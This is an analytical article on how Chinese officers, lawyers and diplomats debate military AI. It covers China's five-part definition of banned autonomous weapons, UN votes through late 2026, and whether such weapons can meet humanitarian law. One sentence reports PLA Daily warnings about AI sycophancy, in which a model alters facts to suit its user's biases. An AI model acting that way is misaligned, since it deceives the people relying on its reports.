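# Chinese debate on the ethics, law and risks of military AI

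## Who writes about military AI ethics in China

Chinese officers, lawyers, security scholars and engineers disagree in print about how artificial intelligence (AI) will change war and whether weapons that use it can stay within the law and under human command. Xi Jinping gave the subject an official push on 18 October 2017, when he told the Communist Party's 19th Congress that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The PLA uses "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) to mean war in which AI and autonomy are central to sensing, deciding and fighting.

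For *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a report from the US research organisation CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) read 52 Chinese articles from the three years after that speech. They found three recurring ethical worries: that machines may fail to tell civilians from soldiers, that people who fight through a screen may grow numb to killing, and that it may be impossible to determine who is responsible for what a machine did.

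Most of this writing concerns "intelligent weapons" (智能化武器), a broad term for any weapons that use AI. Autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, are a narrower category. Kania (2020), a US analyst of the PLA, noted that the line between a very precise "smart weapon" and a partly or fully autonomous one is complex and contested. A Chinese author who worries about intelligent weapons may mean either kind.

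### The institutions

The Central Military Commission (CMC), a Party and state body that Xi chairs, commands the PLA and issues its regulations. Ethical concerns become rules for soldiers only if the CMC adopts them. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the commission's last two members with substantial operational experience. Lim (2026) pointed out in August, in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, that this left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

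The Ministry of National Defense handles military diplomacy and the press but does not command the forces. Its spokesmen state the public position. One of them, Jiang Bin, said on 11 March 2026 that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) carried his remarks.

PLA Daily (解放军报) is the CMC's official newspaper and the most heavily used source on this subject. It supplied 69 percent of the articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan read. It published more than 2,600 editorials and theoretical articles in 2025, according to State Media Monitor's *People’s Liberation Army Daily* (2026), which also lists China National Defense News, China Military Online and the defence ministry's website among the newspaper's assets. Exovera's *Analysis of the PRC’s MND Websites* (2025) traces the ministry's site to a network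 affiliated with the newspaper. A claim that appears in all of these outlets may well come from one publisher, so its repetition should not be counted as independent confirmation.

The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's highest-level institute for military science and reports to the CMC. Its staff wrote more than a quarter of the articles in the CNA sample. How much weight a text carries depends on how it was produced, as War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* shows with two books. Thirty-five researchers at the Academy produced *Science of Military Strategy* and coordinated it with the relevant PLA departments. That makes it good evidence of what the institution has settled on, unlike *Unrestricted Warfare*, which two colonels wrote as individuals.

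Two military universities also matter. The National Defense University educates senior officers and publishes its own *Science of Military Strategy*, which by 2020 treated intelligentized warfare as part of China's strategic outlook. One of its professors, Meng Xiangqing, led the Chinese delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, Asia's main defence forum, in May 2026. The National University of Defense Technology is the PLA's engineering school, and its authors tend to know how the systems work.

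Scholars at civilian law faculties and university security centres are outside the chain of command. They can propose rules in their own names, but their proposals are not evidence of PLA policy, and few of them are likely to have seen a classified programme. A typical publication is Fudan University's *Anthropic and the Risks of AI Military Applications and Their Governance* (2026), in which Jiang Tianjiao comments on the US government's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to allow its model to be used for fully autonomous weapons or large-scale surveillance. Jiang wants international red lines on military AI as soon as possible.

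### What a published article can show

Lim holds that nothing appears in PLA Daily without institutional authorisation. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that the ideas in such outlets "may not represent official policy". Both are right, because the authorities can allow an opinion to be printed without adopting it. In March 2021 the newspaper ran a column in which one writer, Liang, expected unmanned systems to conduct nearly all combat, with very few human casualties, and another, Hong, answered that humans must keep the "right to fire". The column ended by leaving many questions open. A single signed article therefore shows only that the authorities tolerate a view. Printing the same assurance about the commander's final authority year after year (in 153 articles in 2025, by Lim's count) shows an institutional commitment, though Lim adds that it does not prove sincerity.

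Authors also write indirectly. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, explains that recommending policy is the Party's prerogative, so a PLA researcher who worries about accountability will summarise Western scholars who worry about it. When Zhang and Yang of the National University of Defense Technology examined the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons in 2021, with PLA funding, they cited only work from outside China. Much of the literature is therefore ambiguous. A passage on civilians killed by US drones may be a criticism of the United States, a warning about China's own future weapons, or both, and it is rarely possible to tell from the passage alone. Metcalf advises comparing several sources and noticing what the authors leave out.

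Secrecy also limits what outsiders can read. The PLA treats its specific plans for new technologies as state secrets, and in 2022 Metcalf could find no publicly available official PLA policy on AI ethics. Test reports, rules of engagement and legal reviews of weapons would answer most of outsiders' questions, but they are the documents least likely to become public. Access is getting worse. In February 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued measures that restrict what people may post online about the military and who may post it. War on the Rocks reported that the stated aims were to stop false military information and leaks of secrets. Victor (2024), a former senior China analyst at the US Department of Defense, had already named the wider problem in the title of *China's Thickening Information Fog*.

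The absence of a published ethics policy is weak evidence either way. It does not show that the PLA has no policy, and it certainly does not show that the PLA has a good one it keeps secret. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also warn that newspaper writers give technical questions little attention and may describe machines that nobody can yet build.

### The law that the writers invoke

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how wars are fought. Kania found in 2020 that states were coming to agree that this existing law applies to AI weapons, and that they had no consensus on much else. Three of its rules on attacks come up constantly in Chinese writing:

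- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions: attackers must take all feasible care to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

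Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets out all three. Its Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The state need not publish the result, so Chinese practice is hard to observe from outside.

The Martens Clause dates from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 and is named after a Russian delegate. Under the clause, people in cases not covered by a treaty remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Opponents of autonomous weapons rely on it because no treaty in force specifically covers them.

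China is a party to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and to Additional Protocols I and II, so it is bound by treaty to follow the three rules and conduct the Article 36 review. On the basic rules for attacks, Chinese lawyers therefore start from the same text as their European colleagues. The United States, by contrast, never ratified Protocol I. China has also joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. It has not joined the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, or the Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court.

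### What the PLA means by military ethics

PLA authors use "military ethics" to mean more than the restraint a foreign reader will think of, such as whom a soldier may kill and when. In the writings that Metcalf surveyed, military ethics is a political matter, guided by the Party and rooted in Marxist ethics and Xi Jinping's thought, and its purpose is an army that obeys and wins. A 2017 Party slogan gave the order as "Follow the Party! Fight to win! Forge exemplary conduct!" Training aims to produce soldiers with the "Four Haves" (martial spirit, skill, courage and moral character). Instructors hold up models such as Lei Feng, a selfless soldier whom the Party has celebrated since the 1960s, and worry about recruits who care too much for money, individuality and their phones.

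In a 2016 book on military ethics culture, Tang Fang lists knowledge of the law of war and the ethics of developing high-tech weapons among the questions a modernising army must settle. The ethicist Zhao Feng had argued in 2014 that new technologies raise ethical issues of their own. Still, PLA authors seldom discuss ethics for its own sake. They treat conduct as good when it serves the Party's goals. On this understanding, a weapon that acted outside its commander's intentions would be an ethical failure even if it harmed no civilians, because it would have escaped the Party's command.

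### The "squaring the circle" argument

Metcalf, who teaches at the University of Virginia, based his 2022 review on this point. He admits that his evidence is thin. It consists of official statements, general works on military ethics, and a handful of PLA texts that he considers somewhat authoritative.

In a 2020 PLA Daily article, Wu and Qiao wrote about the "ethical black hole" of intelligentized warfare. They feared that long spells on a virtual battlefield would distort soldiers' moral judgement, and that wars would begin more often because they would be cheaper and quicker. They also thought that a side without intelligentized weapons might turn to terrorism, and that responsibility would be very hard to assign because it would be spread across designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors. Liang and Hong also wrote a column in 2021.

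In a 2019 journal article, Cai and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences listed concerns ranging from commercial AI systems that leak data about PLA personnel to a superintelligence that enslaves humanity. They also asked who would be accountable when an intelligent weapon destroys a civilian target by mistake. Zhang and Yang, engineers who cited only foreign work, concluded that the best current weapon system combines human judgement with machine automation.

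Metcalf's main claim, which he bases on these, is that the Party's desire for the military advantage of autonomy conflicts with its demand for absolute control of the PLA. At some point, the operator of an autonomous weapon hands control to software, which PLA doctrine, as he reads it, does not accept. The PLA has to resolve this conflict, and he expected it in the near term to use AI to improve existing capabilities while holding back from full autonomy. He thought it would be surprising if the PLA did not field autonomous weapons once it was satisfied that it had solved the control problem, whatever China's diplomats had said.

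The argument is plausible, but a good part of it is inference. Metcalf says that none of his sources on AI ethics mentions the Party, though he suggests that its role may be implicit. The same texts also fit a more ordinary explanation, which is that officers in any army want weapons that obey orders. Hong based his case for human control on the law of war and on civilian deaths from US drones. Lim studied a far larger body of PLA Daily articles and also found that the reasons given for keeping commanders in charge are "strikingly professional rather than political". The articles argue that only a human can bear the risk and responsibility of war. The political reading rests on what PLA authors write about ethics in general, which is decent evidence of thinking within the PLA but weaker evidence of why a particular author worries about a particular weapon.

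In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) take a position closer to Metcalf's. They describe their study as the first systematic mapping of the domestic debate. They draw on official, military and academic sources and identify three defining principles.

They call one of these principles the "de-universalization" of ethics, meaning that Chinese actors prefer frameworks based on each state's sovereignty to a single moral standard for all. China's 2021 position paper on military AI, submitted to the UN weapons convention, likewise asks countries to observe "national or regional ethical norms". Another principle is the primacy of human control led by the Party, so "human control" in a Chinese text implies a chain of command that ends with the Party leadership. The last is the strategic use of ambiguity, which lets China cooperate abroad without limiting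 its options on national security.

Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson argue that Chinese actors actively debate ethics rather than simply dismissing it. They say the debate takes place on distinct political terms, which create both friction and openings for international rules. Applying the principle of ambiguity is risky because vague wording may be a strategy, but it may also come from a committee that could not agree, and Metcalf thought in 2022 that the PLA was still struggling with the question.

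### Where the writers stand

Few of these authors belong to a camp, and the same officer may hold several of the following views.

- Official spokesmen and delegates want humans to keep the final decision over weapons. In Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*, Meng adds support for a binding treaty "when conditions are mature". Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, find many shades of grey behind that position.
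- Military ethicists and some PLA scientists doubt that machines can distinguish civilians from fighters, or that anyone will answer for the mistakes. PLA legal specialists also treat law as an instrument of struggle, under the doctrine of "legal warfare" (法律战).
- Scholars at the National University of Defense Technology and others with ties to the PLA Air Force expect AI to make crises harder to control, according to a review of Chinese papers in Lawfare.
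- Many experts point to the US lead in military AI as a reason for China to speed up, as CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* reports from Georgetown University's technology-policy centre.
- Technical authors, whose work Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, examined, dwell on the technological obstacles to intelligentized warfare. PLA Daily has taken up a newer fault, AI "sycophancy", in which a model alters the facts to suit its user's biases, as Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reported.
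- Most of the writers in the CNA sample want humans to stay in command, above all at the strategic level, and accept looser control in tactical fighting. A minority expect machines to replace humans entirely as war outruns human reactions.

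## The government's view of autonomous weapons

China's government wants to keep weapons under human control, ban only the most extreme autonomous weapons, and have states agree on definitions before making a treaty. Its diplomats have argued this mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a Group of Governmental Experts discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Gerald Mako of Cambridge explained in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China prefers this forum because the major military powers all belong to it.

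### From a broad worry to a narrow definition

China's position used to be stricter. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), China doubted that LAWS could tell soldiers from civilians and called them "incapable of proportionate decisions". It expected them to make wars cheaper, easier to start and more frequent. It thought national weapon reviews could not remove these worries, because the reviews vary from state to state and their findings are not binding. China therefore supported a binding protocol like the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. It also wanted states to agree first on a definition of LAWS, and it dismissed "meaningful human control" as too vague to use in that definition.

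Kania (2018), *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes a Chinese position paper from April 2018 that defined LAWS by five features: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution. The position paper no longer backed a protocol, but a few days later, on 13 April, the delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate one to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners in the room reported that the delegation stressed the ban was "limited to use only". On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. A ban on use does not formally contradict this, since it leaves a state free to develop the weapon, but Kania concluded that the diplomacy was unlikely to stop Beijing from building its own.

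The 2018 definition also made indiscriminate killing a defining feature of LAWS. In 2016, China had treated it as a danger of LAWS in general and a reason to regulate them. Under the 2018 definition, a machine that can reliably tell a tank from a bus is not a LAWS, however little humans are involved in the attack.

In December 2021, China submitted its next major text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. The paper set out standards for military AI in general, but neither defined autonomous weapons nor called for a ban on them. The ministry wrote that countries should train operators, avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences, treat humans as the "final subject of responsibility", and refrain from seeking absolute military advantage.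 It also wrote that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". The second requirement is weaker than the first because it requires states to try to make a weapon stoppable but does not forbid weapons that nobody can stop.

### The five-part test of 2022

The 2022 text brought the definition and the standards together. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the government proposed to sort autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It reused the five features from 2018, almost word for word, to describe the unacceptable kind:

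- Lethality: the weapon carries a sufficient lethal payload and has the means to deliver it.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination: once the operation has started, nobody has any way to end it.
- Indiscriminate killing: the device kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: the device learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what humans expected.

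China then proposed a legal prohibition for systems with "all of the five characteristics". As a conjunction, the test reads:

Unacceptable = lethal AND autonomous AND impossible to terminate AND indiscriminate AND self-evolving.

A conjunction is true only if every part of it is true. One "no" therefore settles the matter, whatever the other four answers are.

Take an invented loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose it is as bad as the test allows. It kills, it chooses targets without any human involvement, it attacks whatever moves, and it rewrites its own behaviour in flight in ways its designers did not foresee. It does have a working recall signal, though its operator never uses it. The third condition fails, so the munition is outside the proposed ban. (One could argue that a recall signal also defeats the second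 condition. The result is the same.)

A second munition, identical except that it has no recall signal, meets all five conditions, so the ban covers it. But an engineer can take it outside the ban by freezing its software before launch so that it no longer learns, even though this makes it no easier to stop.

| Condition | Operator can recall it | Operator cannot recall it | No recall, but fixed software |
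|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-evolving | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inside the proposed ban? | No | Yes | No |

The munition in the last column would still be illegal to use because it breaks the rule of distinction, but the proposed ban would add no further prohibition.

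A weapon that escapes the ban is not necessarily acceptable. China required acceptable systems to be "always under human control", to comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution, and to allow a human to suspend them at any time. The recallable munition fails this standard because it attacks whatever moves, and the one with fixed software meets none of these requirements. China proposed to prohibit one class and regulate the other, but did not say what states should do with weapons that, like these two, belong to neither. This gap matters in practice because a drone that keeps hunting after enemy jamming has cut its radio link is much more likely to be built than one that meets all five conditions for a ban.

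China also introduced the five features with the ambiguous phrase "include but not limited to". This could mean that a weapon might have to meet further conditions to be banned, which would narrow the ban further, or that some other trait could make a weapon unacceptable by itself, which would widen it. The narrower reading has more support, because China asked for a prohibition only where all five features are present. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a disarmament group's record of the July 2022 session, likewise describes the features as a set.

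### Why China wants the ban to be narrow

China's tone on autonomous weapons was very different in 2022 from what it had been in 2016. In 2022 it argued, first on security grounds, that general prohibitions could undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities". It also said that weapons that depend less on people adapt better to a changing battlefield and survive longer on it, and that military AI could serve a humanitarian purpose by reducing casualties among combatants and protecting civilians.

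China also argues that a broad ban might restrict countries' right to use the technology peacefully, because much of what goes into an autonomous weapon also goes into civilian products. In the 2018 paper that Kania quoted, China had already objected to any "pre-set premises or prejudged outcome" that might impede the development of AI. The foreign ministry's 2021 paper raised the same concern for developing countries, saying they should not face man-made barriers to technological progress.

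On definitions, China wanted the experts to distinguish between remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, between offensive and defensive ones, and between those aimed at equipment and those aimed at people. It warned that a broader discussion would produce more disagreements and make any outcome less likely. It also wanted to set aside autonomy that plays no part in the "killing chain", its term for the steps from observation to attack. A reconnaissance drone, for example, may fly itself without raising a humanitarian concern.

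These are reasonable grounds for not banning all autonomous systems, but they don't explain why the ban should cover only weapons with all five features. A ban on lethal weapons that nobody can stop, for instance, would also allow reconnaissance drones and civilian software. Security needs are the only official reason to oppose that wider ban, because some armed forces may want weapons that keep working after they lose contact with their operators.

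### Whether anything meets the test

Critics say that almost no weapon meets the government's definition of a LAWS. Kania observed in 2018 that it would exclude a system with a failsafe to shut it down if it malfunctioned, as well as a highly autonomous system that had some limited human involvement and could tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. A ban on the remaining systems might be symbolic, and might implicitly legitimise all the others. She compared the definition with the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Because such a weapon can distinguish targets, it would not meet the fourth condition of the government's definition.

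Mako also criticised the cumulative threshold in his Lieber Institute article. He found that it had stayed unchanged through the expert group's 2025 sessions and that it excludes many of the autonomous capabilities China is developing. Systems with these capabilities could still break the law of war, for example by misjudging proportionality in a crowded place. Qiao-Franco and Bode described China as repeatedly supporting a legal ban on LAWS while promoting a narrow understanding of what they are. Reaching Critical Will recorded that, at the July 2022 session, Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, which could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons.

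A further criticism is that no competent armed force would want a weapon that it cannot stop, that kills regardless of target and that develops in unexpected ways, so a state gives up nothing by agreeing never to use one. This applies to the PLA more than to most armies, because its writers care so much about ensuring that weapons do what the commander intends.

Researchers quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online forum post, interviewed Chinese delegates to the expert group and found that they did not consider the definition narrow. The delegates thought that rapid progress could soon make weapons with no human oversight a reality, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. If they are right about the technology, it makes sense to prohibit such weapons before anyone has them. But their forecast addresses only one of the five conditions,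 the absence of oversight. It does not justify exempting a weapon with no oversight because its software is fixed.

A stronger defence of China's position draws on the rest of the 2022 paper. The paper proposed a standard for acceptable weapons as well as a ban, and that standard is demanding if taken literally. The words "at any time" would rule out calling a munition acceptable once its operator could no longer stop it. China also invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so it did not present the test as finished. Existing humanitarian law covers every weapon that the ban leaves out. A defender can also argue that a forum that needs consensus will probably adopt a narrow prohibition or none.

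This is the stronger defence, but its weak point is enforcement. China left each country to choose its own measures for acceptable weapons "based on their own national situation", and called only for voluntary exchanges such as case studies and scenario workshops. The proposal would therefore place legal limits on hardly any weapons, while its provisions for many others would not be binding. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson's "strategic ambiguity" is one explanation, but China would have written much the same text if it sincerely wanted to keep humans in charge without foreign inspectors.

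### Votes, a summit and a deferred treaty

China's statements since 2022 have repeated the principle of human control without widening the test. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2023, has one sentence on the military field, which calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. The promise that AI "always remains under human control" is in a separate passage on how developers should test AI and make it explainable, which doesn't mention weapons. Commentators still sometimes cite the initiative as a commitment to human oversight of weapons, and Mako wrote that it stresses human oversight in military applications. The defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, repeated the "prudent and responsible" wording that November, according to Jiang's *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible'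 approach to AI* (2023).

On 6 November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons before the CCW's next review conference. According to the Lieber Institute article, 156 states voted for it, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. In October, China had told the committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states had agreed on working definitions and scope.

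Three weeks after the vote, China submitted its *Working paper* (2025) to the CCW. In it, China called the convention "the most appropriate forum" for LAWS and hoped for "substantive progress as soon as possible". It asked for a balance between military security needs and humanitarian concerns, and did not mention a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

Governments had meanwhile begun a separate series of summits on the responsible use of military AI. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduced the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the ministry's arms control department, promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and said that relevant weapon systems must always remain under human control. He also said that China would advance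 military intelligentization while staying out of an AI arms race and keeping its policy transparent. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed the final declaration, but China and the United States did not.

The ministry's account gave no reason for this. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, suggested several, though these are informed commentary, not policy. He wrote that China doubted vague phrases such as "responsible use" and feared that the rules would lock in Western countries' lead. It was also catching up quickly in military AI and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems. The complaint about vagueness is a little awkward, since the foreign ministry itself asks countries to be "prudent and responsible". Critics of the five-part test had suspected Jin's last reason, the frankest of them, all along.

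China's position can sound broader in speech than in writing. At the Shangri-La Dialogue in May 2026, according to Global Times, Meng Xiangqing said that China opposes both the development and the use of lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control. He warned that letting algorithms decide matters of life and death could turn scenes from *The Terminator* into reality. Taken at face value, his statement omits three of the five conditions and extends the 2018 ban on use to development. There is no sign that China has put this broader position into a treaty proposal.

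Expectations for a treaty were low by then. In a lecture at Tsinghua University that summer, Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, called a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current climate. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at the event that China and the United States should lead the rule-making rather than wait for Europe. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reported both remarks.

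In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee voted again, this time on a call to negotiate an instrument. Support rose to 163 states. Five voted against, including the United States, Russia and Israel, and nine abstained, including China. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* quoted Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describing China's stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

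The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explained that the expert group had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal nature. China must at least not have blocked those elements. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding text. Russia stopped the first day's proceedings by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups.

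Early on 21 November, the parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. Anews reported both reactions in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

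According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among the major powers opposed. The report did not name China on either side. The outcome still suits China's stated approach, because the talks stay in the CCW and countries will decide on a treaty only after deciding what it would cover. It also leaves China able to block any definition wider than its own.

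## Whether intelligent weapons can obey humanitarian law

In its 2022 proposal, China made compliance with distinction, proportionality and precautions a condition for any acceptable autonomous weapon. Chinese lawyers and military scholars disagree about whether a machine can meet this condition. Some think that the law already covers these weapons, and that people can comply with it by reviewing the weapons beforehand and using them carefully. Sceptics doubt that software can tell a surrendering soldier from one who is reloading. Another argument, which reached Chinese readers partly through an American book, is that a machine might break the law less often than soldiers because it feels no fear or hatred.

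### Existing law, applied in full

*Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law: A Chinese perspective*, published in 2019 on a blog run by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), makes a clear case for applying the existing law. It is not ICRC policy, as a disclaimer on the blog states, nor is it Chinese government policy.

Its writers begin with the Article 36 duty to review new weapons, which they turn into four questions:

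- Does a specific treaty, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, prohibit the weapon?
- Would it cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?
- Is it likely to have the effects of an indiscriminate attack?
- Does it accord with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience (the Martens Clause)?

Existing treaties and the rule against unnecessary suffering would not prohibit most AI weapons. No treaty in force specifically bans autonomy, and a drone that picks its own target can carry the same explosive as one steered by a pilot. Zhu and Long (2019), in *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will transform future war"), explain that the rule on unnecessary suffering concerns how a weapon injures people, while autonomy concerns how it makes decisions. Zhu Qichao directs a strategy institute at the National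 University of Defense Technology, where Long Kun was then a master's student. Their article reviews *Army of None* by Paul Scharre, an American analyst and former soldier, which they had translated into Chinese with a colleague.

The remaining issues are indiscriminate effects and the Martens Clause. A reviewer can hardly judge whether a weapon's effects are indiscriminate without knowing where it will be used, because a munition that is safe over the open sea may endanger civilians in a town.

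The ICRC post concludes that AI weapons come under humanitarian law "with no exceptions". In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including China, also reaffirmed that humanitarian law applies to the development and use of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) cites that decision and describes the existing rules as "technology neutral".

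Passing a review is not enough, of course. A rifle would pass, and a soldier can still murder with it. The post's writers therefore add a duty at the time of use: programmers and end users must take all feasible precautions under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. This is a bolder reading than it looks, because Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a programmer may have finished work years before anyone planned one. There is some sense in it. If the software picks the target, its programmer has made part of a choice that used to belong to an officer. The writers also refuse to treat the weapon as a combatant, since people could then blame its "error" for what they had done. (Which of those people should answer for the harm is a separate dispute.)

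They don't claim that existing law is sufficient, though. They want a new convention with design standards for AI weapons, which must be stricter for more autonomous weapons. They also want states to provide legal advisers to designers and programmers, and to adopt national laws with transparency mechanisms. Their models for the convention include the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, neither of which China has joined. They expect states with AI weapons and states without them to interpret the same rules differently.

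The post does not resolve the problem of software that changes after the review. If a weapon learns in the field or engineers update it every month, the version used in an attack is not the one the lawyers examined. A state could review each new version, but that would only help with changes that people make and know about.

### Distinction

A hypothetical case makes the disagreements easier to see. Suppose an armed force sends an autonomous munition to patrol a road, with instructions to destroy army trucks and the soldiers travelling with them. It finds a column of four trucks carrying ammunition, a military ambulance, and three buses full of civilians fleeing the fighting. One bus is ten metres behind the last truck. A soldier is standing at the roadside with his hands up, and another is lying in a ditch. Jamming has cut the munition's link to its operator.

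Under the rule of distinction, the munition may attack the trucks but not the buses, and it must spare the ambulance even though the army owns it. Zhu and Long report that neural networks have some advantages in telling military from civilian objects, but only for "cooperative" targets, which emit signals that reveal them, such as a transmitting radar. The task is still very hard with uncooperative targets and clutter. An enemy can also deceive the software, and might try something as simple as covering an army truck with a civilian tarpaulin.

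People are even harder to tell apart, because soldiers, civilians, police and insurgents mix on real battlefields. According to Zhu and Long, even professional soldiers, who can analyse a situation, find it difficult to distinguish these groups, and a rigid machine is likely to do worse.

The rule on people who are out of the fight (*hors de combat*) may protect the two soldiers at the roadside. Zhu and Long divide such people into captives, those who clearly show that they want to surrender, and those disabled by wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. They think that a machine could recognise captives fairly easily but would struggle with the other two groups, because it cannot identify a fake surrender or a feigned injury. The ICRC post likewise says that AI weapons can hardly identify a person's "willingness to fight". It adds that they can hardly understand an object's historical, cultural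 or religious value, which matters if the column has stopped beside a temple.

The worry about deception is partly military rather than legal. Engineers could program the munition to spare everyone who raises his hands or lies still. Enemy soldiers would soon learn to exploit that, but the munition would rarely kill a man who had surrendered. A munition with stricter criteria for sparing people would be harder to fool but would kill some people whom the law protects. A force may therefore be able to comply better with the law by accepting a less useful weapon. The sceptics have not shown that this is impossible, but they have given a good reason to think that armed forces won't like the tradeoff.

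The popular press has also raised the problem. In July 2025, after Ukraine claimed that a robot unit had captured Russian soldiers, the Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报 asked whether armed robots without empathy could tell medics, the wounded and civilians apart. Its article *史上首次，人类士兵向机器人部队投降* (2025) ("For the first time in history, human soldiers surrender to a robot force") pointed out that Russia's Uran-9 combat robot leaves the decision to fire with its operator, and not for technical reasons. The surrender in Ukraine would be evidence that software can recognise a surrender only if the software made that judgement without a person watching through a camera.

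Outside China, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the principle and define autonomous weapons too broadly. The wording of the rule supports this up to a point. It forbids combatants to target civilians or attack indiscriminately, but it does not require a weapon that never errs. If an autonomous munition hits a bus, the legality of the attack depends first on what the people who launched it knew about the road. The attack was unlawful if they knew that refugees were using the road and that the munition could not tell a bus from a truck, but it might have been a tragic accident if they had good grounds to expect only army traffic.

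### Proportionality

Suppose the munition identifies everything correctly and aims at the last truck, with the bus ten metres behind. The likely harm to the passengers may still be excessive relative to the military advantage of destroying one ammunition truck.

A machine can at least estimate the harm. If the bus has 30 passengers and each has a one-in-five chance of being killed, the expected toll is:

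30 × 0.2 = 6 deaths

Software might well estimate civilian harm faster and more accurately than a frightened lieutenant, but the military advantage of a strike is harder to judge. Destroying a truckload of shells brings a large advantage if guns at the front will fire them tonight, but very little if the commanders have agreed to a ceasefire at noon. The munition's camera cannot show which is true. Even with that information, there is no agreed way to weigh shells against human lives.

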